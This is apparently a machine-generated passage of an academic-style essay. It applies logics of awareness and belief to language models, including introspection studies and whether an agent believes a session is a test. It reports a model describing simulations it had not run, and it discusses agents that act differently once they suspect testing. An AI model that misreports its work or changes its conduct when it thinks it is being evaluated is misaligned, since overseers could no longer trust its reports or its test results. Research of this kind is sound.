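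Whether this violates necessitation depends on how high a value must be to count as belief. If belief requires certainty, Claude did not believe that it is raining or not raining. If 0.9 is enough, it may well have believed it. With a threshold below 1, an agent with coherent probabilities always satisfies necessitation and monotonicity, because it gives a tautology probability 1 and gives the consequences of a claim at least the probability of the claim itself.

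But such an agent may fail to believe the conjunction of two things it believes. Suppose the invoice agent gives probability 0.92 to the invoice being valid and 0.92 to the supplier being new, and treats the two as independent. With a threshold of 0.9, it believes each claim but not their conjunction, to which it gives a probability of only about 0.85. Elliott's belief lists can describe such an agent, but no possibility correspondence can.

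Monotonicity also requires an agent to have drawn consequences that take work to derive. Filbry and colleagues tested this with descriptions of invented protein classes, giving the models every probability they needed to identify a protein from experimental results. Without a chance to reason first, five open-weight models soon strayed from the correct answer. When three of them could reason, their errors almost disappeared, and Gemma 4 identified the proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian calculator. In a harder version, where the answer had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but could not finish it by reasoning alone. Some of its answers reported simulations it had not run. When given a tool for running code, it wrote a simulation and matched the calculator.

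The contrast fits Elliott's narrow sense of implicit belief, because Gemma needed only time to reason. Turning on reasoning is therefore one way to distinguish between an agent that hasn't finished working something out and one that lacks an idea it needs.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

The introspection conditions require an agent to be right about its own mind. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two results. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that when models judged sentences for grammar, their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

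Much of this debate is about how a model arrives at a report about itself. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, accept as introspection a case where a model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, but reject a model's account of how it wrote a creative text. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) warns that accurate reports alone often can't establish introspection. The formal conditions are less demanding, because they require only that an agent's beliefs about its beliefs be correct. A model that describes itself as a language model because it was trained to say so satisfies them on that point, even if it has never examined itself.

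However, models only sometimes report their internal states accurately. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) planted a concept directly in a model's activations and asked the model about its thoughts. Models sometimes identified the concept correctly, but not consistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used a stricter test, in which the visible text stayed the same and the model had to say whether anyone had interfered and at which position. If awareness means attention, and if a planted concept counts as something the model is attending to, then a model that misses the concept is aware of something without being aware that it is. AU introspection allows this, since it concerns only *unaware* agents, but Modica and Rustichini's definition of awareness rules it out if the agent knows what it knows.

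Self-reports also depend on the context in which we ask for them. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work by Szeider in which reports changed when the context was framed differently, although the task stayed the same. It also cites Kocielnik and colleagues, who found that whether reports predict behaviour depends on whether researchers collect both in the same context.

A model may reject sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" without introspecting, so rejection is an uncertain test of whether it knows its own beliefs. An agent that believes such a sentence, and believes each half of it, is wrong about its own beliefs. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 200 of these sentences. The models mostly judged them odd when a speaker asserted them. When the speaker was only reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53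 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. But the models' judgements did not match the same models' predictions of what a speaker with given beliefs would say. In their reasoning, the models often applied a remembered rule about Moore's paradox, the philosophers' name for the puzzle. A model could therefore reject "I am unaware of the claim that this is a test" by rule, whatever it believed about itself.

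Elliott avoids the 1998 theorem's conclusion by assuming agents that wrongly believe they are unaware of a specific claim. If these agents are otherwise rational, they must violate positive introspection. The experiments make such violations plausible, but they don't show that models hold the false belief. A more direct experiment would tell a model in its instructions that it can't form the thought that a session is a test, and later check whether the model relies on that statement when it describes or plans its own work.

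### What follows when a condition fails

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that fails one of its premises, but such an agent isn't necessarily unaware of anything. A model that never gives a tautology the value 1 may still be able to think about every claim its developers care about. Some failures also still rule out non-trivial unawareness. For example, an agent that violates only necessitation knows nothing if it is unaware of anything.

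The premises also have to hold for every claim in every state. Gemma's one violation in thirty would therefore make a premise false if it reflected the model's beliefs, and even thirty successes would not have guaranteed that the premise was true. An agent that nearly satisfies the conditions can still be unaware of almost every event. In the infinite model built earlier to repair Elliott's argument, KU introspection fails at only one world, yet at another world the agent is unaware of all but four events.

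A failure is more useful for choosing between models. The table covers failures in an agent's beliefs, not errors in reporting them. Sentence lists are "regular" if they obey the two usual restrictions and "free" if they don't.

| Condition that fails | Models it rules out | Models it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent claims get the same attitude | Standard models, Fritz and Lederman's partitions, Elliott's lists, Holliday's model | Sentence lists, the lattice and topics, if the agent has no attitude to one of the claims |
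| Awareness extends to negations and conjunctions | All of the above except free sentence lists | Free sentence lists |
| The agent believes the tautologies and consequences it can entertain | Standard models, partitions, the lattice, regular sentence lists | Elliott's lists, without his condition on tautologies if that is what fails; free sentence lists |
| The agent is right about its own beliefs | The original lattice, regular sentence lists | Elliott's lists, free sentence lists, a lattice without the accuracy and introspection requirements |

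A possibility correspondence can represent contradictory beliefs, like those the Llama verdicts suggest, only if the agent believes everything. Elliott's lists can contain both E and "not E" without containing all the other events. Free sentence lists are compatible with every row of the table, but only because an analyst can choose their contents to fit almost any agent, so their fit tells us little.

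### "This is a test" and "this is not a real deployment"

Suppose we ask two copies of the invoice agent about the same session. One gives probability 0.1 to "this is a test", and the other gives 0.3 to "this is not a real deployment". In the four-state model these are the same event, because every session is either a test or live work. With the scores used earlier, the agent should pay at once if the probability of a test is below 2/15, so a copy that acts on 0.1 pays and a copy that acts on 0.3 queries the invoice.

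The agent may have noticed a possibility that the analyst left out. For example, a sales demonstration with made-up invoices is neither a test nor a real deployment. If the agent assigns such a demonstration a probability of 0.2, its answers are coherent, and the analyst needs two more states, one with a valid invoice and one without. To exclude this explanation, we can tell both copies that every session is either a test or a real deployment and never both, as Imel and Qi did for their red and blue tokens.

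If the gap remains, we can ask both questions in one chat. Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that a strong model will then usually give matching answers. In that case, each session can have its own coarse-grained beliefs, and the original gap was between two copies of the model. We could also describe the gap using Hawke and colleagues' separate frames of mind, one for each question.

Suppose instead that the agent gives the two claims probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 in the same chat. The finer contents of the lattice and the topic-based account can't explain this either. They can separate the claims only by letting the agent have an attitude to one and none to the other. But an agent that gives both claims a probability is aware of both, and once its vocabulary covers tests and deployments, the claims are true in exactly the same states it considers possible. Even a sentence list that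 contains both sentences gives them the same status. To fit two different probabilities, we would have to let the agent believe sentences one by one, with nothing to connect them.

It seems better to treat each answer as a noisy measurement of one degree of belief, as Smolin and Wilder do. Averaging the two, as Imel and Qi did with their paired answers, gives 0.2. This makes the answers consistent by construction, but not necessarily accurate. By the last round of Imel and Qi's simulations, the averaged answers were closer to the truth than answers to the better of the two original wordings for only one model in three.

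The finer models better describe an agent that has no attitude to one of the claims. Suppose the invoice agent often says in its reasoning that this is not a real deployment and that no supplier will receive any money, but never considers whether someone is testing it. Some agents in Taraz and colleagues' simulated company came close to this. If the agent knows that every session is either a test or a real deployment, Fritz and Lederman's partitions imply that it is already attending to the claim that this is a test, because that claim and the claim that this is not a real deployment are the same set of states. A model with topics can represent the agent as attending only to deployment, which is a better description if the agent starts to behave differently as soon as someone uses the word "test".
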